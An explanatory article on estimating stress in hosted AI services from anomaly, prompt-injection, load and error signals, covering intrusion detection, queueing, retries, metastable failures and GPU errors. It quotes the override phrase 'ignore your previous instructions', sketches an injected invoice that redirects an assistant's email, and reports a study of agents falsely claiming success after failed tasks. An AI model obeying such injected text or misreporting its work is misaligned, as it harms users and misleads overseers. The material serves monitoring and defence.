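# Estimating stress on an AI system from its sensors: anomaly rates, signs of attack, load and errors as inputs to risk

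## What a stress estimate is and what it is used for

A stress estimate is a number, or a set of probabilities, for how likely a running AI system's computing environment is to be overloaded, faulty or under attack. Engineers compute it from measurements taken while the system runs, such as queue length, the number of failed requests and the share of inputs that look unusual. The estimate is used to judge risk, including how much harm could follow from the system's present condition and what the operator should do about it. The methods come from older fields, mainly intrusion detection (noticing break-ins to computer systems), reliability engineering, statistics and the safety of autonomous vehicles and robots. None of these fields has a standard for estimating stress, and the word has no agreed definition or unit for AI systems.

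### One bad window, several explanations

Consider a company that hosts an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant has tools: it can search the web, read customers' documents and send email. It handles 10,000 requests in each five-minute window, and a day has 288 such windows. The company, the assistant and all the numbers are fictional. One afternoon answers slow down, and four signals (quantities that the company measures while the service runs) stand like this:

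| Signal, per five-minute window | Usual level | Usual window-to-window spread | Current reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged as anomalous | 100 | 30 | 190 |
| Prompt-injection hits | 20 | 8 | 36 |
| Percentage of time stalled for resources | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Failed requests | 50 | 15 | 95 |

The first row comes from an anomaly detector, a program that compares each request with a record of normal ones (the baseline) and flags those that look different. The second counts hits from a classifier trained to detect prompt injection, which is text, often hidden in a web page or document, meant to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Stalled time is the part of the window during which work was waiting for a processor, memory or storage. The spread is how far a normal window typically is from the usual level, so 125 flagged requests would be unremarkable, but 190 are unusual.

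A busy hour could produce all four readings. New customers send long documents in languages that are rare in the baseline, each request takes more work than usual, some requests time out, and the injection classifier makes a few extra mistakes on the unfamiliar text. A fault could also produce them, if one server drops out, the others take over its work, and a broken document reader passes garbled text to the model. An attack could produce them too, if somebody is trying out injected instructions on the assistant in bulk and many of the failures are tool calls that the permission system refused.

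The operator needs to know what is causing the stress, because the remedies differ and some of them do damage when the diagnosis is wrong. Adding servers helps in a busy hour but mostly raises the bill during a flood of hostile traffic. Blocking the sources of the traffic stops an attack, but in a busy hour it turns away customers. A restart may clear a fault, but after a break-in it may also wipe out the evidence.

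OpenAI went through this confusion in public in November 2023. Its incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), starts with an investigation at 12:03 Pacific time on 8 November and records a fix 38 minutes later, but the outages continued. The company first described the traffic as resembling a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a service until it cannot serve anyone else, at 19:49, almost eight hours after the first entry. CNN's Kelly, in *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack*, reported that users that day saw a message that the platform was at capacity, which they would also see in a busy hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pointed to unexpectedly high interest in the company's new features, according to The Stack's *ChatGPT says major outages may be due to DDoS attacks*. The same article reports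 that OpenAI's engineers made the opposite mistake when ChatGPT launched, taking a surge of genuine users for a DDoS attack.

Similar symptoms on the same morning can also have unrelated causes. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all went down. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called the coincidence unusual. OpenAI later attributed its outage to a routing error, while SpaceX attributed Grok's to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor, a coding tool that relies on models from several providers, also failed, and its makers blamed the problems at Grok and Claude. An engineer who watched only Cursor's own servers would have seen errors with no local cause. The providers identified no common cause for the three big failures, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT,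 Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, so whether they were connected remains open.

### Stress, anomaly and risk

Stress here means a hidden condition of the computing environment (overload, fault or attack) that makes failure or harm more likely. Nobody measures it directly. Even overload, the most mechanical of the three, has no obvious measure. The Stack quotes OpenAI's Evan Morikawa as saying that the company found no simple measure of processor use when it scaled up ChatGPT, and that its engineers had to monitor a particular store of graphics-card memory instead.

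An anomaly is an unusual reading, whatever its cause. It is evidence about stress, but either can occur without the other. A maintenance job that moves large files once a month looks anomalous if the baseline covers only three weeks, even though nothing is wrong. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password and behaves like the account's owner may produce no unusual readings.

The people who send inputs are not the only source of anomalies in them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. It lists hardware and software faults among the causes, such as a camera that produces blurred images or a module that calculates temperature in Celsius for a system that expects Fahrenheit. Faults like these can give the model unusual data even when conditions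 around the system are normal. The paper also says that autonomous systems change behaviour over their lifetime because of faults, varying resources, changing user needs and cyber-attacks, a mixture similar to the causes of the fictional company's bad afternoon.

Risk adds consequences. For each harmful event *i*, take its probability *p* and its severity *s*, multiply them, and sum over the events:

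$$\text{risk} = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

The same level of stress can therefore carry very different risks. An assistant that only answers questions about opening hours can do little harm during an attack. One that can send email might send a customer's file to a stranger, and a small chance of that may be a greater risk than the near-certainty of slow answers. High stress with low risk is common, as is low stress with high risk when a system has dangerous permissions.

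Stress estimates have no common unit, so a reported stress of 0.7 could be a probability, a position between the best and worst time windows on record, or a weighted average with weights chosen by hand. Figures from different companies are not comparable until both companies publish how they computed them. Within one company, a new baseline can change the number even if the servers behave as before.

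### Origins in intrusion detection

The idea of inferring a hidden condition from unusual activity is older than AI services. In a 1980 technical report, James Anderson observed that intruders using other people's accounts might be detectable because they depart from the account owners' usual habits. Dorothy Denning turned this into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her system records what users and programs do, builds statistical profiles of their normal behaviour, and reports departures from them. The design does not depend on a particular computer, weakness or type of intrusion.

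Detecting attacks by looking for abnormal use assumes that someone who exploits a system's weaknesses will use the system abnormally. This is very plausible for some attacks. A person guessing passwords produces an unusual number of failed logins, and a person who monopolises a shared resource produces unusually high activity on it while other users' activity falls. The assumption is weaker for an insider who misuses legitimate access. Even if every attack were abnormal, most abnormal activity could still be innocent.

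Denning's approach is now called anomaly detection. Its counterpart, misuse detection, searches traffic for known attacks, using either descriptions written by engineers or a classifier trained on examples. For prompt injection, a rule that looks for the words "ignore your previous instructions" catches that phrase and gives the analyst a clear reason for the alarm, but it misses the same request in other words. A trained classifier generalises further, though still from the attacks in its training data. An anomaly detector may catch a new attack, but it will also flag harmless messages that are unusual, such as one from a customer who writes in Basque.

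The two kinds of detector also differ in what an alarm means. According to the *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020), a misuse detector treats both attacks and normal traffic as recognisable classes, whereas an anomaly detector models mainly normal traffic, and the observations that fall outside it may have nothing in common. An anomaly detector's alarm is therefore vaguer, because it means only that an observation deviates from normal by more than some amount. The fictional company runs one detector of each kind. Its 36 injection hits are fairly specific evidence of attack, while its 190 anomalous requests would fit any of the three explanations.

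### From signals to a response

*Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bace and Mell, 2001), an early guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described many such systems as having three parts: sources of information, analysis and response. NIST replaced it with the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007). NIST never finalized a 2012 draft revision and has since retired it, noting that the comments it had gathered no longer fitted the relevant technologies or threats. The 2007 guide is still in force, and it predates hosted language-model assistants by well over a decade.

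For a stress estimate it helps to split the analysis into three, which makes a chain of five steps:

1. **Signals.** Choose what to measure and over what window. The fictional company has picked four signals and five minutes.
2. **Common scale.** Express each reading relative to its own baseline. Forty-five extra failed requests and six extra percentage points of stalled time cannot be added as they stand.
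3. **Combination.** Merge the scaled readings into one number, or into separate probabilities for overload, fault and attack.
4. **Risk figure.** Attach the harmful events that each condition makes more likely, with their severities. A runtime risk model repeats this calculation while the system operates.
5. **Response.** Decide beforehand what happens at which level, and who or what does it.

The main reason to combine the four signals, rather than use a simpler system of separate alarms, is that moderate rises in several signals at once can be stronger evidence than a rise in any one alone. This is true only if the signals carry partly independent information. If slow servers cause both the stalls and the failures, the company has in effect counted one fact twice. A single number also doesn't show which signal moved. It may be enough for deciding whether to wake an engineer, but choosing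 between adding servers and blocking traffic requires the separate probabilities, or at least the four original readings next to the total.

Bace and Mell divide responses into active ones, where the system intervenes automatically, and passive ones, where it reports to people who are then expected to act. In the example, an active response might remove the assistant's permission to send email until the readings settle, and a passive one would page the engineer on duty. Either response has to be planned before an alarm occurs, and Hodge and colleagues include this planning in the deployment stage of an autonomous system, as a strategy that sets out the immediate actions after an alert, the assessment of its impact and the steps to repair the problem.

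Developers' arguments that a system is safe rest on assumptions about where and how it will run. A record of stress estimates over weeks can also show when those assumptions no longer hold, and the safety argument with them. If the company tested its assistant when it stalled 4% of the time and the usual rate has since risen to 9%, the test results no longer reflect the conditions the assistant runs under, even if no single window set off an alarm.

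### How good is the alarm?

Suppose the company sounds an alarm whenever its estimate passes some threshold, and lets this run for ten days, or 2,880 windows. Afterwards its engineers go through the logs and decide which windows really were stressed. The counts, again fictional, are these:

| | Stressed windows | Normal windows | All windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| No alarm | 20 | 2,660 | 2,680 |
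| Total | 80 | 2,800 | 2,880 |

The *detection rate* is the share of stressed windows in which the alarm sounds, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of normal windows in which it sounds, here 140 of 2,800, or 5%. The *base rate* is the share of all windows that are stressed, here 80 of 2,880, or about 2.8%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that sound in stressed windows, here 60 of 200, or 30%.

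The false alarm rate is the share of normal windows that raise an alarm, which is 5% in this table. People often confuse it with the share of alarms that are false, which is 70%. The two differ because normal windows outnumber stressed ones by 35 to 1. Attacks are usually much rarer than stress in general, which lowers precision further. An engineer who gets 20 alarms a day, 14 of them false, may well stop reading them.

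All of this depends on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the 80 stressed windows but also raises false alarms in more of the 2,800 normal ones. Researchers often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) because it does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random stressed window higher than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

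The AUROC can be roughly calculated from the table by using the alarm as the score, 1 for on and 0 for off. The stressed window scores higher than the normal one when its alarm is on and the normal window's is off, which has probability 0.75 × 0.95, or 0.7125. The two tie with probability 0.275, and ties count as half, which adds 0.1375. The same ten days therefore give an AUROC of 0.85, which seems good, but a precision of 30%. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it would stay at 0.85 even if stressed windows became ten times rarer and nearly every alarm were false.

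The column headings "stressed" and "normal" can also be wrong, because engineers assign these labels afterwards, from logs and with incomplete knowledge. In 2023, OpenAI took most of a working day to describe its own outage as a likely attack. A company that labelled its time windows that afternoon would have attributed several hours of them to the wrong cause.

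## Measuring load and errors

Two of the fictional company's four signals, stalled time and failed requests, concern load and errors. Load is the demand on a system relative to what it can serve. Web companies measured both load and errors long before anyone hosted a language model, and most of what they learned still applies. The way a language model uses memory is new, and so are software agents that report a job as done when it isn't.

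### Google's four signals

Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends latency, traffic, errors and saturation to anyone who can measure only four things about a service. Latency is the time a request takes. Traffic is the demand on the system, which for a website is usually measured in requests per second. The fictional company's 10,000 requests per window come to about 33 per second. Errors are requests that fail. Saturation is how full the service is, judged by its scarcest resource.

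Failed requests can be very fast, because a server that has lost its database may return an error at once. Many such errors can lower average latency while the service is failing, so Google recommends tracking the latency of failed requests separately. Google also counts a response as an error if it has a success code but the wrong content, or if it is correct but arrives later than promised. Counting errors at the entrance to the service catches most outright failures, but only an end-to-end test can detect wrong content.

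Averages hide slow requests. A service can have an average latency of 100 milliseconds even if one request in a hundred takes five seconds, as long as the other 99 take about 50 milliseconds each. Google therefore counts requests in latency bands (under 10 milliseconds, 10 to 30, 30 to 100 and so on). Its engineers treat a rise in the 99th percentile (the time within which 99% of requests finish), measured over a window as short as a minute, as a very early sign of saturation.

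Long windows hide short peaks in the same way. Even a one-minute average of processor use can miss spikes that delay users, and the fictional company averages over five minutes. It could keep that window and still see the peaks if each server sampled processor use every second and recorded how many samples fell in each 5% band.

### Utilisation and waiting time

The obvious measure of saturation is utilisation, the share of time in which a server is busy. It misleads because waiting time doesn't rise in proportion to it. The simplest model of a queue has one server, requests that arrive at random, job lengths that vary randomly around a mean (with an exponential distribution) and unlimited room to wait. If *S* is the mean time to do a job, λ the number of arrivals per second and ρ = λ*S* the utilisation, the mean response time *T* follows in two steps:

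1. The average number of requests in the system is λ*T*, the arrival rate times the time each one stays. A new request finds that many ahead of it, and each still needs *S* on average. (With this distribution, a job that has already started needs as long, on average, as a fresh one.)
2. The new request waits for all of them and then takes *S* itself, so *T* = λ*T* × *S* + *S* = ρ*T* + *S*.

Solving for *T* gives

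$$T = \frac{S}{1-\rho}$$

For a job that takes 100 milliseconds on an idle server, the results are:

| Utilisation | Mean response time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 200 ms |
| 80% | 500 ms |
| 90% | 1,000 ms |
| 95% | 2,000 ms |
| 99% | 10,000 ms |

Raising utilisation from 90% to 95% doubles the time users wait, even though the change looks small on a graph of utilisation. Averaging utilisation over time makes long waits even harder to see. A server that spends half an hour at 45% and half an hour at 95% has an average utilisation of 70%, for which the formula gives a wait of 333 milliseconds. However, most requests arrive in the busy half-hour, and the mean wait over all requests is about 1,400 milliseconds.

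Real services depart from this model. When many servers share one queue, waiting times stay low up to a higher load and then climb more steeply. A language-model server also works on many requests at once. The formula is therefore a guide to the shape of the curve and shouldn't be used to predict a particular service's latency.

Real queues also have a limit. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a server whose queue holds ten requests for each worker, with each request taking 100 milliseconds to process. When the queue is full, a request takes 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting. After that the server usually rejects new requests, so latency stops rising while errors climb, and an engineer watching only latency would think the overload had levelled off.

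High utilisation can also be harmless. If the company runs a low-priority job overnight on processors that nobody else needs, utilisation may approach 100% without delaying any customers.

### Pressure stall information

Utilisation doesn't measure how much work is waiting. Linux, the operating system on most servers, has measured this since version 4.20 through a feature called pressure stall information. *PSI* (Weiner, 2018) explains that the system records how much time tasks lose to shortages of each of three resources (processor, memory and storage) and reports the result for each in up to two lines.

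The "some" line gives the share of time in which at least one task was stalled, and the "full" line gives the share in which every task with work to do was stalled at once. Facebook's *Getting Started with PSI* explains the difference with two tasks over one minute. Task B waits 30 seconds for memory, and task A also waits during 10 of those seconds, so "some" is 50% and "full" is about 17%. When "some" is high, work is taking longer, although the machine may be getting as much done as before. A high "full" figure means the machine is getting less done, because nothing could proceed for part of the time.

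Each line gives averages over the last 10, 60 and 300 seconds and a running total of stalled time in microseconds. The trouble has just begun if the 10-second average is far above the 300-second one, and is passing if it is far below. The running total catches brief stalls that hardly move the averages, and engineers can use it to measure stalls over any window they choose. Suppose the "some" total for memory on one of the fictional company's servers grows by 12 million microseconds in a normal five-minute window, which is 12 seconds out of 300, or 4%. In the bad window it grows by 30 million, or 10%.

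Programs can also ask Linux to alert them when stalls pass a limit, such as 150 milliseconds of waiting for memory within one second. For the processor, "full" has no meaning across a whole machine, because when tasks are waiting for a processor, it is busy running another task. Current versions of Linux set that figure to zero, so the zero does not indicate a low load.

Lost time is a better sign of stress than a busy processor because it measures harm to the work. The overnight job in the earlier example would raise utilisation but leave the stall figures near zero, as long as nothing had to wait. But a harmless nightly backup can also raise those figures when it competes for storage, because Weiner's "some" line counts a stalled backup just as it counts a stalled customer request. Linux can report the figures separately for each group of tasks, so the company could exclude the backup.

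### Signals from language-model servers

Linux's pressure stall information covers CPUs, main memory and storage. Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory, so a shortage there may not appear in these figures.

A model first reads the whole prompt, then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token read or written, the server keeps intermediate results in GPU memory so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a model with 80 layers that stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer, at two bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 33 gigabytes. OpenAI's engineers had to monitor this store when they scaled up ChatGPT. When it fills up, the server must make new requests wait, or drop a conversation's results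 and compute them again later, which adds work when the server is already heavily loaded.

| Signal | What a rise can reveal | Ordinary event that also raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | Requests are waiting for a place, or servers are slow to read prompts | A customer pastes in long documents |
| Queue length | Requests arrive faster than the servers finish them | A customer's scheduled job sends thousands of requests on the hour |
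| Memory held by running conversations | The service is close to the number of conversations it can serve at once | Users keep longer chats open |
| Tokens per request | Each request costs more work, perhaps because somebody is trying to exhaust the service | A new version of the model writes longer answers |
| Failed tool calls | A tool is down, or the permission system is refusing actions that an attacker injected | A supplier changes its interface |

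Tokens per request matter because the number of requests is a poor measure of traffic. The fictional company may serve its usual 10,000 requests and still be overloaded if the average request has grown from 1,000 tokens to 5,000. Time to first token depends on prompt length as well as the queue, so the company should compare it among prompts of similar length. It should also record refused tool calls separately from those that timed out, since refusals may point to an attack and timeouts more often point to a fault or overload.

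### Timeouts and hardware errors

A timeout is a failure that uses up capacity. In one of Google's examples, a caller allows 10 seconds for an answer, but an overloaded server takes 11 seconds to start on the request. If the server then does the work anyway, it uses processor time on an answer the caller has stopped waiting for.

Timeouts can also turn a small fault into a large one. Google describes a service with 1,000 workers that receives 1,000 requests per second and normally needs only 100 of the workers. Then 5% of requests, all of which depend on one broken part of the storage, begin to hang until they time out after 100 seconds. Those 50 requests per second would occupy 5,000 workers, but the service has only 1,000, so about 80% of all requests fail. A web-search tool that hangs could do the same to an assistant whose workers wait for it, and the error counter would show widespread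 failures although only one tool had broken.

Hardware errors may never reach users. GPU memory uses error-correcting codes that can repair a single flipped bit and can detect, but not repair, two flipped bits. A growing number of repairs may be an early sign of a failing part, but engineers can use this sign only if the system logs the repairs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 855 days of error logs, from January 2022 to May 2024, from Delta, a research cluster with 1,168 GPUs. Delta didn't log repairs, so its record of memory errors includes only those the hardware couldn't repair.

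Uncorrected memory errors were rare. Memory went more than 30 times as long between errors, on average, as the rest of the GPU hardware. Errors on NVLink, the connection between GPUs in one machine, occurred somewhere in the cluster every 6.9 hours on average. About two thirds of them led the running job to fail, so the number of hardware errors cannot be used as the number of failures. In the other third, the job finished normally, which the researchers attribute to NVLink detecting damaged data and sending it again.

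The number of errors in a log can exceed the number of separate faults. A faulty GPU can log the same message repeatedly, so Cui and colleagues merged identical messages from one GPU that came within five seconds of each other. One kind of error can also lead to another. When a GPU lost contact with its power-management unit, errors in its memory-management unit followed in 82% of cases, and the memory-management errors nearly always ended the user's job. A stress estimate that treated the two error types as independent evidence would count many of these faults twice.

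Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) has newer data from a cluster of 504 GPUs that trained a large language model between August and December 2025. Lablup, which builds software for running such clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days, about one every three days. Ten of them left an error code from the GPU driver. The other seven left none, and they included cases where machines had slowed down without stopping. Training stalls if even one machine is slow, but the operators had no measurement of speed at each step, so they found slow machines only by comparing whole sessions.

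Lablup also searched 751 measurements for early signs of the ten failures with codes. No single measurement stood out across the different types of failure, which supports using several signals together. But ten failures is a small sample, and some of the 751 measurements will look unusual before any given failure by chance. The report would therefore be weak evidence for any particular warning sign, and it doesn't show that combining signals works better. Both clusters ran research or training jobs, so their rates may not apply to a service that answers customers around the clock.

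Silent data corruption is harder to find than any of these. A processor computes a wrong result without raising an error, so error counters miss it. Operators can look for it by running a calculation with a known answer, or by repeating the same work on two machines and comparing the results. Both methods take machine time from other work and find only the faults that the test happens to trigger, so a count of zero silent errors mostly reflects how much testing was done.

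### How retries feed load

Software usually responds to a failed request by trying again. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the software retries up to three times, the average number of attempts per request is

$$1 + p + p^2 + p^3$$

The second attempt happens only if the first fails, the third only if the first two fail, and so on. With half of all attempts failing, this comes to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or 1.875. A request fails for the user only if all four attempts fail, which has probability *p*⁴. For the fictional company's 10,000 requests per window, the formula gives:

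| Share of attempts that fail | Attempts made | Requests that fail for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,101 | 0 |
| 10% | 11,110 | 1 |
| 50% | 18,750 | 625 |
| 90% | 34,390 | 6,561 |
| 100% | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The failure rate of attempts can rise from 1% to 10% with hardly any change in the last column. A company that counts only the failures its users see will miss this increase, so it should also record the ratio of attempts to requests. In an overload the attempts aren't independent, because a retry made moments after a failure will probably meet the same full queue. More requests then fail for good than the table shows.

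The formula treats *p* as fixed, but retries raise it during an overload. In Google's example, a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. Clients retry those 100 a second later, on top of the next 10,100, so the server receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The excess keeps growing by 100 every second. Retries also multiply across layers of software. If the user's browser, the front end and the back end each retry three times, one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, attempts on an already overloaded database.

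### Metastable failures

An overload can outlast its cause. Bronson and colleagues named this pattern and described it in general terms in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), based on years of operating large systems. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues then looked for it in hundreds of public incident reports in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022).

Huang and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Some background activity temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, the senders retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the background activity stops, capacity returns to 1,000, which is enough for the original 700. But the server is still receiving 1,400, so requests keep failing and the retries continue. An engineer who investigates at this point finds no visible cause, because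 the machine is healthy and the number of customers is normal.

The search found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Where the reports gave a duration, the failures most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and engineers usually had to turn requests away before the system could recover. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable. Companies publish reports mainly on severe outages, so the search can't establish how common metastable failures are among outages in general. Many of the reports also lacked detail, so the researchers sometimes had to judge whether a failure was metastable.

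Brooker (2021) welcomed the attention to the problem but thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated how new it was, because control engineers, hospitals and operations researchers know it well. This dispute over credit doesn't affect the problem's consequences for measurement.

Load signals can look normal until the event that triggers an overload. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests per second, behind a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90% of the traffic. When the system serves 3,000 requests per second, the database receives 300, just within its limit. If the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000, ten times what it can handle. Companies run systems this way on purpose because it is cheaper. A stress estimate based on current readings can detect the overload, but not how close the system was to one it couldn't recover from by itself.

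*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulation and small-scale imitations of a service to predict the conditions under which the service becomes vulnerable to such failures. In daily operation, the most useful measure to add is the number of requests completed before the user gave up. During a metastable failure this number stays very low while the processors are busy, which distinguishes the failure from a busy but healthy hour. The ratio of attempts to requests also helps, and it should guide the response, because restoring servers without cutting retries may only prolong the overload.

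### Agents that claim success after failing

All the error counts so far depend on some part of the system detecting the failure. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, can tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it has issued none, and every request in the exchange may still return a success code. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success and measures how often it happens and how well software can detect it.

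Advani mainly analyzed 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. After each run, a program checks whether the system's records are in the correct final state, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent claimed. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these by the wording of the agent's last message and found 616 in which it claimed to have finished the job. He checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them.

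False successes made up 45% of failures for the airline and 48% for the shop, but only 3% for the telecoms company. The telecoms share may be lower because the simulated customer there could check the outcome independently, though Advani notes that a single such setting can't separate this from other differences. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

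Advani then trained a simple classifier on word patterns in the transcripts to tell false successes from real ones. When it flagged the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best language model judge caught 13% on the same runs at the same flag rate. Advani attributes the judges' poor results to their treating a confident closing message as evidence that the task was done.

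The 50% precision depends on how common false success is, and about 7% of the runs the classifier sorted were false successes. If the fictional company's requests were similar tasks with the same rate, the classifier would flag 1,000 of the 10,000 requests in each window, find about 500 false successes and miss about 190. If only 0.7% of the requests were false successes, about 9% of its flags would be correct at the same threshold. The classifier also did much worse when Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse, with an AUROC of 0.70 at best. A new service would need its own labelled examples, and 50 to 100 of each kind recovered most of the lost performance.

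Checking a record of the action, where one exists, is safer than judging the transcript. The fictional company can compare the emails its assistant claims to have sent with the mail server's log and count every mismatch as an error. This might add many cases to the 95 failed requests in its bad window, or none. Advani's runs didn't vary the load on the tools, so we don't know whether agents falsely claim success more often when their tools are slow or failing.

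## Measuring anomalies and signs of attack

The fictional company's other two signals are the number of requests its anomaly detector flags and the number of hits from its prompt-injection classifier. Linux can time a stalled task directly, but a request is only unusual compared with other requests, so both counts depend on choices about what to compare and what threshold to set. Both also include false positives, even on days when nothing is wrong.

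### How an isolation forest works

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, is a common anomaly detector. It cuts the data at random places and counts the cuts needed to separate one observation from all the others. Unusual observations need few cuts. Unlike Denning's design, it does not build a profile of normal behaviour.

Suppose five requests have lengths of 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 9,000 tokens. A cut at a random length between 900 and 9,000 has a 96% chance (7,800/8,100) of falling between 1,200 and 9,000, which isolates the longest request in one step. The 1,000-token request has neighbours on both sides, so isolating it takes at least two cuts, and about 3.5 on average.

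A real detector uses several features of each request, such as its length, the number of tool calls and the share of characters from rare alphabets. It works as follows:

1. Draw a small random sample of requests from the baseline, often 256.
2. Pick a feature at random and a random cutting point between its lowest and highest values in the sample. Split the sample there.
3. Repeat step 2 on each part until every request is alone. The cuts form a tree.
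4. Build many such trees, often 100, each from a new sample.
5. Send each new request down every tree, count the cuts it passes before it reaches an end, and average the counts.

Larger samples need more cuts, so the method divides the average count *h* by *c*(*m*), the typical count for a sample of *m* observations, and turns the result into a score *s* between 0 and 1:

$$s = 2^{-h/c(m)}, \qquad c(m) = 2H(m-1) - \frac{2(m-1)}{m}$$

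Here *H*(*k*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*. For a sample of 256, *c* is about 10.2. A request that takes an average of 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, one that takes 15 scores 0.36, and one that takes 4 scores 0.76.

Small samples make the method both fast and more accurate. In a large sample, an unusual request may have normal ones close by, and separating them takes many cuts. Many similar anomalies can also form a dense group in which each one is hard to isolate. If the company rebuilds its forest from traffic that includes 1,000 copies of the same attack, the copies may score as normal, so it should keep a separate count of near-identical requests.

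### Why the anomaly rate is never zero

The detector flags a request when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The fictional company set the threshold at the score that 1% of its baseline requests exceed, so the detector flags about 100 of every 10,000 ordinary requests even when nothing is wrong. Those 100 are the most unusual requests in a normal window. The useful measure is how far the count departs from 100. In the bad window the detector flagged 190 requests, 90 more than usual, but the count alone doesn't show which 90 are extra.

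If each request had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the count in a window of 10,000 requests would typically vary by about 10 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). In the company's records, the count varies by 30, because unusual requests arrive in batches. For example, when one customer uploads fifty scanned contracts, the detector flags most of them. An engineer who relied on the formula instead of the records would raise false alarms on many normal afternoons.

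The threshold also has to stay fixed while the traffic changes. Some software can reset it for every batch of data so that it always flags a chosen share. If that share were 1%, the company would get 100 flags per window both on a quiet day and during an attack. The flagged requests might still be worth reading, but the anomaly rate would be useless as a signal.

A forest can also flag far more normal data than its operators would accept. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, tested one on recordings from a water-treatment testbed. The test covered 1,400 time steps, about 23 minutes, and included four attacks: a falsified water level, rapid switching of a valve, frozen sensors and a slow drift in one sensor. The forest caught only the frozen sensors, and it flagged 273 benign windows. The paper reports this as 19.5%,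 which is the share of the whole run, but it is about 23% of the benign windows because the attacks took up 200 steps. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but might also have missed the frozen sensors.

The researchers' own detector caught all four attacks, each within one window of its start, and flagged no benign windows. It computes trends, variation and valve switches over 30 seconds and applies four hand-written rules, one for each type of attack. It calls a language model only when no rule applies, rejects physically impossible answers, and raises an alarm only if most of several neighbouring windows agree.

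This is weak evidence for language models as detectors. Kampourakis and colleagues tuned the rules to this plant, validated them on the same four attacks, and compared the result with a standard forest. Replacing a small LLaMA model with GPT-4.1-mini did not change the final results, which suggests that they depended mostly on the rules. A longer run covered 10,000 of the dataset's 449,920 rows and set off alarms in two more short stretches. The researchers inspected both and judged the behaviour to be abnormal.

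### Unusual inputs

Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an input lies from a model's training data. One common method uses a neural network to turn each input into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that inputs with similar content get similar lists. The detector then finds, say, the ten nearest known examples and averages the distances to them. If 99% of normal inputs have an average distance below 0.6, the detector flags a new input whose average is 0.9.

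Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish several reasons a model might fail on an input. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions a European car was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training data may include too few examples of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that was in the training data because of how the developers set up the training. A measure of distance from the training data should catch the Chinese sign and may catch the rare one. It will probably miss a failure caused by the training setup, because the sign is close to examples in the training data.

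Many harmless changes raise the anomaly rate, so a high rate doesn't show that the model's answers are wrong. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes while the correct answer for a given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, a camera system trained on daytime images receives different images at night, but a stop sign still means stop. If the fictional company wins a large customer in Finland, its anomaly rate will rise and stay high until it updates the baseline, even if the model handles Finnish well.

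A company that rents a language model usually has no access to the training data, so it has to compare new requests with its own past traffic. This comparison measures what is new to the company, but the training data may contain many similar requests.

An attack written in ordinary language does not raise the anomaly signal. For example, an invoice might include a polite request that the assistant send future correspondence to a new address. The baseline contains many invoices and many polite requests to change an address, so neither the document nor the sentence is far from normal.

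### System logs

Programs write a line to a log when something happens, such as a login or a crash. Before a detector analyses these lines, other software usually strips out the details, so that "login failed for user anna from 10.0.0.7" becomes "login failed for user * from *". The detector can then count how often each type of line occurs in a stretch of the log, check whether the lines come in their usual order, and flag new types.

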